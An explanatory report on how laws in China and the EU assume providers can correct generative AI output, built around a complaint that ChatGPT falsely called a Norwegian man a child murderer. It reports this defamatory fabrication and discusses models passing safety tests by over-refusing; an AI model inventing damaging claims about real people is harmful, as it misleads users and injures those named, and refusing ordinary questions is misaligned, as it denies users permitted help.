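# Technical feasibility assumptions in laws on generative AI content

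## What does it mean to correct an AI model's output?

Generative AI services such as ChatGPT produce text, and often images or sound, at a user's request, and some of this output is false or illegal. Laws in China, the European Union and elsewhere require providers, the companies or people that offer these services, to act when such content appears. Some of these laws state or imply that the provider must change the AI model itself so that the content does not come back. Which of these duties rest on the assumption that a provider can edit a trained model roughly as a newspaper edits its website, and which can a provider meet in another way, such as by changing the software around the model?

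Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons and trying to murder the third, and sentenced to 21 years in prison. Holmen has never been charged with a crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of sons he has. He complained to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and got a template reply. In March 2025, noyb, a Vienna non-profit that brings data protection cases, filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and "fine-tune" the model so that it gives accurate results about him (noyb, 2025).

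A provider could grant either of those two requests without the other. The case has since moved to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, and noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026, so no regulator has yet decided what correcting the output would involve in this case.

### Deleting a stored copy

Removing content from a website is a familiar operation, as the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) on X (formerly Twitter) illustrates. In October 2023 a person asked X to erase posts that other users had uploaded about them when they were a minor. X's response did not satisfy them, and their complaint reached the Irish regulator through the French one. X agreed to remove the posts in November 2024, more than a year after the request, but the record mentions no difficulty in finding or deleting them.

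A few weeks before it signed off that case, the Data Protection Commission closed a complaint against OpenAI that went differently. The complainant had asked for a copy of all their personal data that OpenAI had used to train any model. By OpenAI's own account, its training text does not link information to particular identities and has no index like a search engine's. OpenAI said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and had found nothing when it did, but that such a search would miss other passing mentions of the person. It offered to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs, but the offer did not cover models it had already trained.

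Training data is also easier to correct than the model itself, because it is a collection of texts. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a developer can find an item in a training dataset and delete it before training starts, much as in a database. Nobody can find and delete an item in the trained model this way.

### How a model comes by a sentence

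A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, with a fixed procedure for combining them with a piece of text. The procedure produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training sets the weights. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and has it predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Every document affects the same weights, so no document has its own location in the model. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) says the weights hold statistical associations between tokens rather than stored documents or web addresses.

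Developers then continue the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, or on ratings of the model's answers. This step, called fine-tuning, is a form of post-training. It turns a predictor of text into something that answers questions, follows instructions and sometimes declines. Fine-tuning alters the same weights rather than adding a list of facts that someone could later edit.

To produce an answer, the service usually draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Because of this random drawing, called sampling, the same question can get different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. So if Holmen asked his question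 again and got a harmless answer, he still would not know whether the next person to ask would get an answer about a murder.

It is tempting to suppose that a false answer must come from a false document somewhere in the training data. Kalai and colleagues show that it need not. They imagine a pool of statements, half of them true and half of them falsehoods picked at random, and use the model's own probabilities to sort the pool: a statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Call the share of statements that end up on the wrong side $e_{sort}$, and the share of falsehoods in the text that the model generates $e_{gen}$. Then

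$$e_{gen} \ge 2\,e_{sort} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that the model could plausibly make, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated its probabilities are, which the authors argue is little after pre-training. For birthdays the fraction is tiny, since each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. If the model has no way to tell true birthdays from false ones, sorting is a coin toss, $e_{sort}$ is about one half, and nearly every birthday it generates is wrong. The proof assumes training data with no errors at all. A related bound concerns facts that occur only once in the training data: if 20% of birthday facts do, one should expect a model fresh from pre-training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

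Models learn spelling because it follows patterns, but the details of a private person's biography in Trondheim mostly don't follow any. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) adds that pre-training data has no labels marking sentences as true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent text to imitate.

The theorem applies to models before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can greatly reduce false statements. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its older model o4-mini answered wrongly 75% of the time and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered wrongly 26% of the time and declined 52% of the time. The share of right answers was about the same (24% and 22%), so the newer model made fewer errors because it declined more often. This reduction is spread over all subjects and gives no assurance that output about any one person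 will be accurate.

In Holmen's case, there may be no false training text to delete. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Per Meyerdierks and Marek Steffen Jansen, 2026) says that hallucinated statements about people are new content and do not reproduce incorrect training data. That isn't true of every false answer, since training text contains errors that a model can repeat, but nobody has identified a false source for the story about Holmen. A noyb spokesperson said the organisation could not work out why ChatGPT had produced it, according to press coverage on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* page.

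### The model and the system around it

Holmen used a system that includes a language model as one component. Hamburg's data protection authority based a July 2024 discussion paper on this distinction between system and model, as IAPP's *Ghosts in the algorithm* reports. The system also includes the provider's standing instructions, filters that check requests and answers, tools such as web search, and users' accounts with their saved conversations. A provider can change any of these without changing the model's weights.

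Web search seems to have changed what ChatGPT says about Holmen. After his question, OpenAI released a version that searches the web when someone asks about a person. In its press statement *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb wrote that ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. In its formal complaint of the same day, it said only that a repeat might now be less likely. The service adds the text of the pages it finds to the model's input, and the probabilities of the next tokens then depend on that text as well as on the weights, so the same weights can produce a murder story without search and a correct answer with it.

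noyb objects that the incorrect data may still be inside the model, and that Holmen cannot be sure it has gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole thing. "Data" is a loose word for it if no false record ever existed. What may remain is a tendency to produce the story. That is still worth worrying about, since the tendency could surface again wherever someone uses the model without the search tool.

### Four things a law can demand

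Holmen's complaint, and the laws that might support one like it, can involve any of four outcomes. These are easy to confuse because a single deletion from a website often achieves most of them.

ChatGPT saved the conversation in which the false story appeared under a permanent link, and noyb noted in March 2025 that it was still there. A law can require the provider to take down this copy, and OpenAI can delete it just as X deleted the posts, but the deletion will not change what ChatGPT tells the next person.

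A law can require the provider to stop producing particular content. Providers do this through suppression, which means training the model further to make an output less likely, or filtering it out before it reaches the user. The model's weights may still encode the information. Bogen and colleagues stress that these methods make the output less likely but do not rule it out. They also tend to block too much. A block on Holmen's name would stop the false murder story, but also every true sentence that names him. A filter also has to contain some description of what it blocks, so the provider keeps a record of the information the person wanted removed.

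A law can instead require the provider to state the truth, which is correction in the strict sense. The provider cannot meet this requirement by having the model stay silent, as it could if the law only required it to stop making a false statement. In an earlier complaint, from April 2024, noyb asked OpenAI to rectify or erase a public figure's wrong date of birth. By noyb's account, OpenAI answered that it could not correct the date and could only block it on certain prompts. A provider can use search to supply a true statement from outside the model. To change the model itself, it can attempt model editing, a small change to the weights aimed at a single fact, or retrain on corrected data, which is how Bogen and colleagues think a legal right to correction might work. In Holmen's case, the right correction is not obvious. He is not a public person, and the best reply to "Who is Arve Hjalmar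 Holmen?" may well be that the service has no reliable information.

Finally, a law can require the provider to remove the underlying data from the model, which means ending the influence of particular training data on the weights. The only method that clearly achieves this is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch. Alternatives that require less computation are called machine unlearning. Removal does not guarantee suppression. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who deletes every text containing a certain telephone number and retrains the model. The new model can still generate the number because it has learned from other numbers what telephone numbers look like. Similarly, if OpenAI deleted every document that mentions Holmen, ChatGPT would know less about him but might still invent something when asked.

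### Result, effort and time

Any of the four demands can be a duty of result or a duty of effort. A provider breaches a duty of result whenever the forbidden output appears, but breaches a duty of effort only if it failed to take reasonable measures. The difference hardly matters for a stored copy, since a provider that tries to delete a file will normally succeed, but it matters a great deal for future output because the model samples its answers. Suppose OpenAI reduced the chance of the murder story to one in a thousand per answer. If a thousand people then asked about Holmen and each answer were an independent draw, the chance that at least one person would read the story is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. OpenAI would probably be in breach of a duty of result. Under a duty of effort, a regulator would examine how OpenAI got to one in a thousand and whether it could reasonably have done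 better.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on which noyb relies, requires a company to make every "reasonable" effort to delete or correct any false personal data it handles, and to do so "without delay". noyb requests an order that the model produce accurate results about Holmen, which reads more like a demand for a specific outcome than for effort. This difference could explain much of the disagreement over his case.

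There are also intermediate standards. In a 2019 ruling that Bogen and colleagues discuss, the EU's Court of Justice required Google's measures to "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" users in the EU from reaching links that Google had to drop from searches for a person's name. Bogen and colleagues expect regulators of generative AI to settle on something similar and ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, not whether the results are perfect. Their prediction may be right, but the team includes employees of Google and Microsoft, which would have to meet the standard, alongside academic lawyers and computer scientists.

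Time limits differ in the same way. Some laws set a fixed number of hours or days, and others use a word such as "promptly" or, as in the GDPR, "without delay". A fixed limit can determine the method of correction even if the law doesn't name one. A provider can delete a conversation or block a name within a day, but it cannot retrain a large model from scratch that quickly, and Bogen and colleagues describe the cost of doing so as often prohibitive. A 24-hour limit therefore in effect requires deletion or blocking, even if the legislator wanted the model itself corrected. "Promptly" allows slower remedies, but nobody knows in advance at what point the provider is late.

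The table sets the four demands against the places where a provider could try to meet them.

| Demand | Stored copy | Filter or other part of the system | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take down this copy | Yes, by deleting it | No | No | No |
| Stop producing this content | No | Yes, though some versions will get through | Yes, by further training that makes the content less likely | In part, by retraining without the related data |
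| State the truth instead | No | Yes, if search supplies the fact; a filter can only block | Possibly, by further training or model editing | Possibly, by retraining on corrected data |
| Remove the underlying data from the model | No | No | Approximately at best | Yes, by deleting the data and training a new model |

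## What do China's rules require when a model produces illegal content?

In 2023 China adopted the first binding rules written specifically for generative AI. They require a provider that discovers illegal output to correct it, for example by training the model further. A draft also set a three-month deadline for that training, but the adopted rules do not include it.

### The draft and the final text

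The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published the draft for comment in April 2023. Article 15, as translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), covered content that broke any of the draft's requirements, whether the provider noticed it or users reported it. In addition to "content filtering and other such measures", the provider would have had to prevent "repeat generation" within three months "through such methods as optimization training", the Chinese rules' term for further training of an existing model, for example by fine-tuning.

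Article 14 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires a provider that discovers illegal content to "promptly" take measures such as stopping generation, stopping transmission and removing the content. The provider must also "employ measures such as model optimization training to make corrections" and report to the authorities. The CAC and six other agencies issued the final, binding text on 13 July 2023, and it took effect on 15 August. *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (Luo, Dan and Ponder, 2023) lists the draft's three-month deadline among the requirements that the agencies dropped from the final text.

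| | April 2023 draft | Interim Measures (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Content that breaks any requirement of the draft | Illegal content |
| Immediate action | Filtering and similar measures | Stopping generation, stopping transmission, removal and similar measures |
| Further action | Optimization training or similar methods | Optimization training or similar measures |
| Aim of the further action | To prevent repeat generation | To make corrections |
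| Time limit | Three months for preventing repeat generation | "Promptly" for the immediate action |
| Report to the authorities | Not in Article 15 | Yes |
| Truth of the output | Must be "true and accurate" | Provider must take "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Fine set by the rules themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The removal of the deadline is the most visible change, but the new aim probably matters more. Under the draft, a provider whose model repeated the content in the fourth month would apparently have failed to comply, however well it had trained the model. Because a service draws its answers at random, no provider can guarantee that an answer will never recur. Article 14 requires a correction but doesn't specify how complete it has to be.

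The Interim Measures also have a narrower trigger than the draft. The draft required true and accurate output, so DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers about Adam Kalai's birthday would have been enough to require more training. The Interim Measures prohibit "fake and harmful information" and output that infringes a person's reputation. Those prohibitions very likely cover an invented murder conviction, like the one ChatGPT gave Arve Hjalmar Holmen, but not a wrong birthday.

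The agencies softened the rule on training data in the same way. The draft required providers to be able to "ensure" that the data were true, accurate, objective and diverse, but Article 7 of the final text requires them only to take effective measures to increase these qualities. The agencies thus turned several duties of result into duties of effort within about three months.

### The objections of 2023

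In May 2023, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun told their clients that Article 15 would be hard to carry out. In *Highlights of the Draft Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Duan, Cai and Zou (2023) argued that technical bottlenecks made it difficult to trace the source of offending content and to retrain the model so that the content would not return. They also doubted that it was fair to hold providers responsible in every case, since users can find ways to extract illegal content from a service.

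Article 15 never required the provider to find the origin of an unwanted answer, though they were right that the origin is hard to find, if there is one at all. A developer can make such an answer less likely by fine-tuning the model on examples of better answers, without knowing why the model gave it. The more serious objection is that retraining is difficult. This is an argument against a duty to prevent all repetition, but not against a duty to reduce it.

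Zhang (2023), in *China's New AI Regulations*, called the same three months a "grace period". She thought the authorities knew that generative AI was hard to control, and that the clause might spare them from shutting down too many products. This is a reasonable guess about their motives, but the draft gave less protection than "grace period" suggests. Article 15 allowed three months for stopping a model from generating the content again, but no such delay for filtering, and it did not suspend the penalties elsewhere in the draft.

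In *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) welcomed the removal of the "controversial" deadline from the final text because this left providers some flexibility. They thought the agencies had listened to industry and taken the technical limits into account. They also wrote that the agencies had deleted a duty to stop generating illegal content on discovering it. That is hard to reconcile with Article 14, which lists stopping generation as the first measure.

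The flexibility makes compliance less certain for providers. Under the draft, a company that finished its training in week ten had clearly met the deadline. Now it would have to argue that ten weeks was soon enough. It could point to the English translation of Article 14, where "promptly" applies to stopping and removing the content, not to the training. On that reading, the article sets no time limit for correction.

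### What "such as" permits

Article 14, like the draft, lists optimization training only as an example of a corrective measure. A provider could therefore cite other measures, such as giving the model new standing instructions, connecting it to web search, or switching to a different model. Model editing and machine unlearning would presumably qualify too, although the article mentions neither.

It is less clear whether a provider can correct a model with a filter alone. The structure of Article 14 suggests it can't, because the article first requires providers to stop generation and remove content as immediate measures, then adds a duty to correct. If blocking the output satisfied both requirements, the duty to correct would add nothing. Luo and colleagues paraphrase this duty as rectifying the issue, "including through model optimization", which seems to mean that some training is always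 required.

However, many providers cannot train the model they use. The Interim Measures define a provider as anyone who uses generative AI technology to offer a service, including through a programming interface, which lets one company's software use another company's model. Luo and colleagues note that this could cover both the developer of a model and a company that builds a product on it. A small company that rents a model this way may control only its own instructions and filters. If Article 14 always required training, that company could not comply without the developer's help.

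The most workable reading of Article 14 is probably that the provider must make a lasting change that makes the content less likely to return, but may choose how. A permanent filter rule could count, but deleting one conversation could not. No reading of Article 14 requires the provider to remove the influence of particular data from the model's weights or to show that the content can't come back.

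### Responsibility and the authority's deadline

Other articles of the Interim Measures are stricter. Article 9 makes providers responsible "as the producers of online information content", even though a chatbot user's question helps shape the answer. Chinese law had usually held producers directly liable for their content, and services that carry other people's content liable only if they knew or should have known of the infringement. Article 4 bans content ranging from obscenity to incitement to subvert the state, with no exception for rare or accidental output.

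Taken by themselves, Articles 4 and 9 create a duty of result, so every illegal answer is a breach. Article 14 sets out what the provider must do next, much as a carmaker liable for a faulty brake may also have to recall the car.

Under Article 21, penalties come first from existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where these have no applicable penalty, the authorities can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to make corrections "in a set period of time". If the provider refuses, or the circumstances are serious, they order it to suspend the service.

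So a provider can still face a deadline, but an official sets it for each case. Three days would leave time for little more than adding a filter rule, while three months would also leave time for training the model. Article 21 does not require the official to consider what is technically possible in the time allowed.

A foreign service that breaks the rules may never have to make corrections. Under Article 20, the CAC can notify other bodies to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice could mean blocking access from China.

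China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding an article that commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring. In its newsletter AI Safety in China, Concordia AI, an organisation that follows Chinese AI policy, reads the article as creating no new binding obligations for developers. On that reading, the article adds no duty to correct a model.

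### A pass mark of 90 percent

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, defines how safe a model has to be, which the Interim Measures do not. China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and its standardisation agency issued the standard in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it, alongside universities and state bodies, so the figures it sets presumably reflect what large providers thought they could achieve.

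SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to contain none of 31 listed risks, a share it calls the "qualified rate". Eight of these risks concern "core socialist values" and include separatism, terrorism, pornography and false and harmful information. Nine are forms of discrimination. The other fourteen include intellectual property infringement, defamation, privacy violations and, for services such as medical information, grossly inaccurate content.

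The standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output, before any other processing. A provider therefore cannot reach the 90% pass rate by putting a strict output filter on a model that often fails. The definition seems to allow standing instructions, since these shape the answer as the model produces it. Even so, this requirement comes closest of the Chinese rules to regulating the model's weights, though it allows one failure in ten.

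An appendix describes how to measure the rate. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a test bank, and people check the model's answers. The assessor also draws at least 1,000 questions for a technical check, which uses keywords or classifiers (models that sort text into categories). The model has to reach 90% in both checks, so in a sample of 1,000 it can give up to 100 answers that contain a listed risk and still pass.

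A model could do very well on this test by refusing every question, because a refusal would normally contain none of the risks. The standard also limits refusals for this reason. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to elicit illegal content, and answer all others. The assessor draws at least 300 questions of each kind. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second. With 300 of each, it may wrongly answer 15 and wrongly refuse 15.

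The appendix also sets minimum sizes for the materials behind these tests.

| Material | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Update at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 200 for each "core socialist values" risk, 100 for each discrimination risk | Weekly |
| Test bank for generated content | 2,000 questions | 50 for each of those 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | Monthly |
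| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 20 for each of the 17 risks | Monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 20 for each listed topic, such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups, gender and health | Monthly |

The bank of questions that the model should answer checks for overblocking. It includes politically sensitive subjects, so a provider cannot have its chatbot refuse to discuss Chinese history. But the listed topics do not include private individuals. If a Chinese provider blocked every question about someone in Holmen's position, it would break the general rule that the model must answer ordinary questions, but the test would probably not detect this.

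The 90% figure applies to test questions chosen to cover the listed risks. Most users ask about other things, so the figure does not mean that one in ten everyday answers may be illegal. Users can also see fewer bad answers than the model produces, because the provider can filter its output. If a model fails on 10% of the test questions and the filter catches 95% of those failures, users would see a bad answer to 0.5% of the questions.

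The rate is also an average over all 31 risks, so it is a poor measure of any one of them. A bank of 2,000 questions may contain only 50 on separatism. A model that failed all 50 would lose about 2.5 percentage points and could still pass comfortably on this measure. One false story about one person would barely change the rate. How much the test can prove about any particular correction is a separate problem.

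The standard also allows for imperfect training data. A provider may not use a source if more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy", a Chinese category for undesirable material. It must filter data from the remaining sources before training. The appendix then calls for a manual check of at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96% must be acceptable, so a sample of 4,000 could pass with 160 unacceptable items. If a provider later finds such an item, the standard does not require it to remove the item's influence from a trained model.

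These numbers differ in status. The 90% rate is in the main text, but the refusal thresholds and the sizes of the banks are in an appendix that the standard labels "for reference".

### Repair after launch

The standard is more specific than Article 14 about problems a provider finds in a running service. The provider must deal with them promptly and improve the model through "targeted fine-tuning of instructions, reinforcement learning, and other methods". Instruction fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and reinforcement learning trains it on scores for its own answers. Both methods suppress the bad answer by changing the model's weights, but neither identifies or deletes the data that led to it.

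The standard also requires providers to employ people who monitor the service, collect complaints and improve the output in response. Providers must repeat their safety assessment after an important update, which is sensible because training that fixes one fault can cause another.

An assessor checks the repair work mostly by reviewing documents. The appendix calls for descriptions of the monitoring methods and emergency measures, and records of how the provider handled safety issues. It doesn't call for retesting the model with prompts from past complaints. A provider that fine-tuned its model and kept good records could pass this part of the assessment even if the model still occasionally gave the answer that prompted the complaint.

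Machine unlearning appears once in the standard, as a possible remedy for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model and triggered by a particular input. The drafters evidently knew about unlearning but did not propose it for illegal output or personal information.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee that also prepared GB/T 45654, has issued separate guidance for serious incidents. Its emergency response guide, released in September 2025, divides incidents into ten categories, including illegal content, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) treats the guide as mainly a tool for content control.

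According to AI Safety in China, the guide ranks incidents on four levels by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale misinformation that threatens national security is at the highest level. The provider has to classify the incident, contain it and report it to the regulator if it is significant. Containment can include suspending the service or retraining the model. Retraining is too slow to contain an incident that is already spreading, so a provider would probably suspend or block first and retrain later, which is the same order as in Article 14.

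### Models that run on a user's device

All of this is easiest for a provider that runs the model on its own computers, because one change there reaches every user. If the model runs on a user's phone or laptop, the provider cannot block an answer as easily, and the standard has special rules for this case.

The device must have a security module that reviews the model's output with keyword libraries or similar technology. It must keep safety logs that it can upload or export. When the device is online, the provider must update the keywords regularly and send new security settings. The provider must also be able to repair security vulnerabilities in the model, for example by sending a patch. When a major new version is available, the provider must repeatedly remind users who have not updated for a long time.

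Reminders are a weak measure because users who stay offline or ignore them can keep using the old model and keyword list. The drafters seem to have accepted that a correction will reach some devices late and others never.

Models that anyone can download are even harder to correct, because the developer has no access to the downloaded copies. Chinese rules mostly avoid this problem by regulating services. According to AI Safety in China, a group of Chinese legal and industry experts wrote in *Science* that the country's AI regulation exempts scientific research and the open release of models. Anyone who uses a downloaded model to offer a service to the Chinese public becomes a provider and must correct the model. That provider at least has a copy of the weights and can train them.

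### Filing and enforcement

The standard is only recommended, and its force comes mainly from the filing process. Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures, services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. According to the FAR.AI talk *AI Policy in China*, providers assess themselves and, at the time of the talk, largely followed a TC260 document from February 2024, the forerunner of GB/T 45654. The introduction to the new standard describes it as support for filing, testing and evaluation. A provider could try to file without meeting the 90% rate, but it would have to explain why.

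It is less certain how closely companies follow the standard once their service is running. *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found it unclear how closely Chinese companies would follow such standards while rushing to develop new models.

The clearest recent example of enforcement against chatbots comes from a CAC campaign against AI misuse. By 2 September 2026, the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Most of this looks like ordinary takedown work, which does not change the models.

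The campaign also reached the large chatbots. The regulator pressed ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, the providers of Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, to inspect their services and get better at identifying and intercepting content harmful to minors, according to the news outlet 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026). The headline calls this *zhenggai*, or rectification, which is also how Luo and colleagues translate the duty to correct in Article 14, although interception is done by a filter. Xinhua reported that the four services tightened their review of training data and output, and that the authorities in Beijing told platforms to upgrade their review systems to catch new variants of banned material.

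Xinhua's report mentions no order to retrain a particular model. This is only weak evidence that no such orders exist, since regulators may well give them privately during filing or inspection. But it does suggest that the CAC is willing to publicly describe better screening as a sufficient response, even though Article 14 mentions training.

Newer rules add duties for particular kinds of service. In April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies published measures on AI companions and similar human-like chatbots, and the measures took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A companion chatbot that generates content for the public presumably also falls under Article 14.

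### A tolerated failure rate

A pass mark of 90% assumes that providers cannot remove every illegal output from a model. Weekly keyword updates, monthly changes to the test questions and fine-tuning after each discovery also make sense only if new failures keep appearing. China's rules assume that a provider can change a model's behaviour by training it further. This assumes much less than the idea that a provider can find a piece of content inside the model and delete it. The April 2023 draft came closer to that stronger assumption, but the agencies dropped it before the rules took effect.

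However, this tolerance has a weak legal basis because it comes from a recommended standard, while the prohibitions in Article 4 are binding and set no acceptable failure rate. The Interim Measures contain no clause protecting providers that pass the tests, and Chinese courts decide separately whether a provider owes damages to someone its chatbot has harmed. A model with a qualified rate of 99% can still breach Article 4 with one answer. The authority may then ask the provider to improve its screening or order it to suspend the service, depending largely on how serious it considers the answer.

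## Do the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act require illegal outputs to be corrected?

The EU has no counterpart to Article 14 of China's Interim Measures. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, does not require a chatbot's provider to correct an answer merely because it is illegal. One provision comes close, but it concerns only sexual material and started to apply on 2 December 2026. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and other intermediaries, requires companies to act against illegal content, but it deals mainly with content that users upload and is poorly suited to chatbot answers.

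### A law about products

Article 1(2) of the AI Act, as reproduced in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists what the Act contains, and no item on the list concerns illegal output in general. The items are rules for putting AI systems on the market, bans on certain practices, requirements for high-risk systems, transparency rules, rules for general-purpose models, enforcement provisions and measures to support innovation.

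The AI Act is mostly a product safety law. A provider must meet its requirements before selling an AI system, and must fix or recall the system if it doesn't meet them, as the maker of a lift or a toy must. Other laws determine whether a particular answer is illegal. For example, Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint about being falsely described as a convicted murderer relies on the GDPR.

Five provisions are still relevant to illegal output. Some of their dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026.

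| Provision | Whom it binds | Applies from | What could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20, corrective action | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Any repair that works; otherwise disabling, withdrawal or recall |
| Article 93, Commission requests | Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Whatever the Commission requests, up to withdrawal of the model |
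| Article 50(2), marking | Providers of generative AI systems | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | A mark in the output |
| Code of Practice, Measure 1.4 | Providers of general-purpose models that sign the code | On signing | Technical safeguards of the provider's choice |
| Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb), sexual material | Providers of AI systems, and professional users who make such material on purpose | 2 December 2026 | Filters and other safeguards, if they are good enough |

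### Repair, disable or withdraw

Article 20 of the AI Act contains the Act's most explicit duty to correct. If the provider of a high-risk system has reason to think the system does not comply with the Act, it must "immediately take the necessary corrective actions". The provider can bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications or assesses creditworthiness, and safety components of products such as medical devices. A general chatbot is not normally high-risk, so Article 20 would not have helped Holmen.

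An illegal output does not trigger this duty by itself. Suppose a recruitment tool summarises job applications and once invents a criminal record. The summary may be defamatory, but a single error hardly shows that the tool lacks the appropriate level of accuracy that Article 15 requires, though frequent errors probably would. The provider could then retrain the model, have other software check each summary against the application, or switch the summaries off.

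Article 20 has no feasibility clause, meaning wording that limits a duty to what is technically feasible, reasonable or proportionate. It hardly needs one, because a provider can disable a system on its own computers even if nobody can edit the model reliably. Downloaded models are again an exception.

The Omnibus postponed these rules from August 2026, mainly because the technical standards were late. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply remain exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives the provider of an older system some reason to avoid a thorough repair, which might count as a significant change.

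For general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and underlie products such as ChatGPT, the Act relies on the Commission's powers. *Article 93*, on the European Commission's AI Act website, allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk only if it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, may first hold talks with the provider, and the Commission can make any resulting commitments binding. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request.

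The measures the Commission requests could include further training, but Article 93 does not prescribe a technique. The power is also much too drastic for most illegal outputs. No regulator is likely to have a model withdrawn over a false story about one man in Trondheim, because withdrawal would disrupt every product that depends on the model.

### Marking synthetic content

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video, with some exceptions, to mark the output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it as AI-generated. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the Act's best-known feasibility clause, which requires the technical solutions to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account costs, the limitations of different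 types of content and "the generally acknowledged state of the art".

The duty to mark the output is in the preceding sentence, which does not contain this clause. On a literal reading, a provider can therefore argue about how well its mark should survive cropping or paraphrasing, but not about whether to have one.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, the Commission's guidelines list several possible techniques for providers, and a voluntary code of practice requires its signatories to use two of them. Signatories must attach digitally signed and time-stamped metadata, and embed an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. Software around the model can add the metadata. A common way to watermark text is to favour certain tokens during sampling, which leaves the weights unchanged.

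The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* excludes source code and short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters from the duty to mark AI-generated output. Marking doesn't make illegal content legal or less likely to be generated. Holmen would have had the same complaint if ChatGPT had perfectly marked the murder story as AI-generated.

### Copies of training data

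Copyright is the one area where the EU came close to regulating what a model retains from its training data. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers can show that they meet this requirement by following the copyright chapter of a second voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025). In Measure 1.4, signatories promise to use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing training content in ways that infringe copyright.

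The drafters changed their minds several times about where these safeguards should operate. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) follows the measure through four drafts. The first draft applied to systems built on a model and would in effect have required output filters. The second applied to the model itself but still concerned output too similar to protected works. The third addressed memorisation, the tendency of a model to store passages of its training data closely enough to repeat them. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* reports that signatories would have made "reasonable efforts" to keep a model from memorising so much that it repeatedly produced infringing output.

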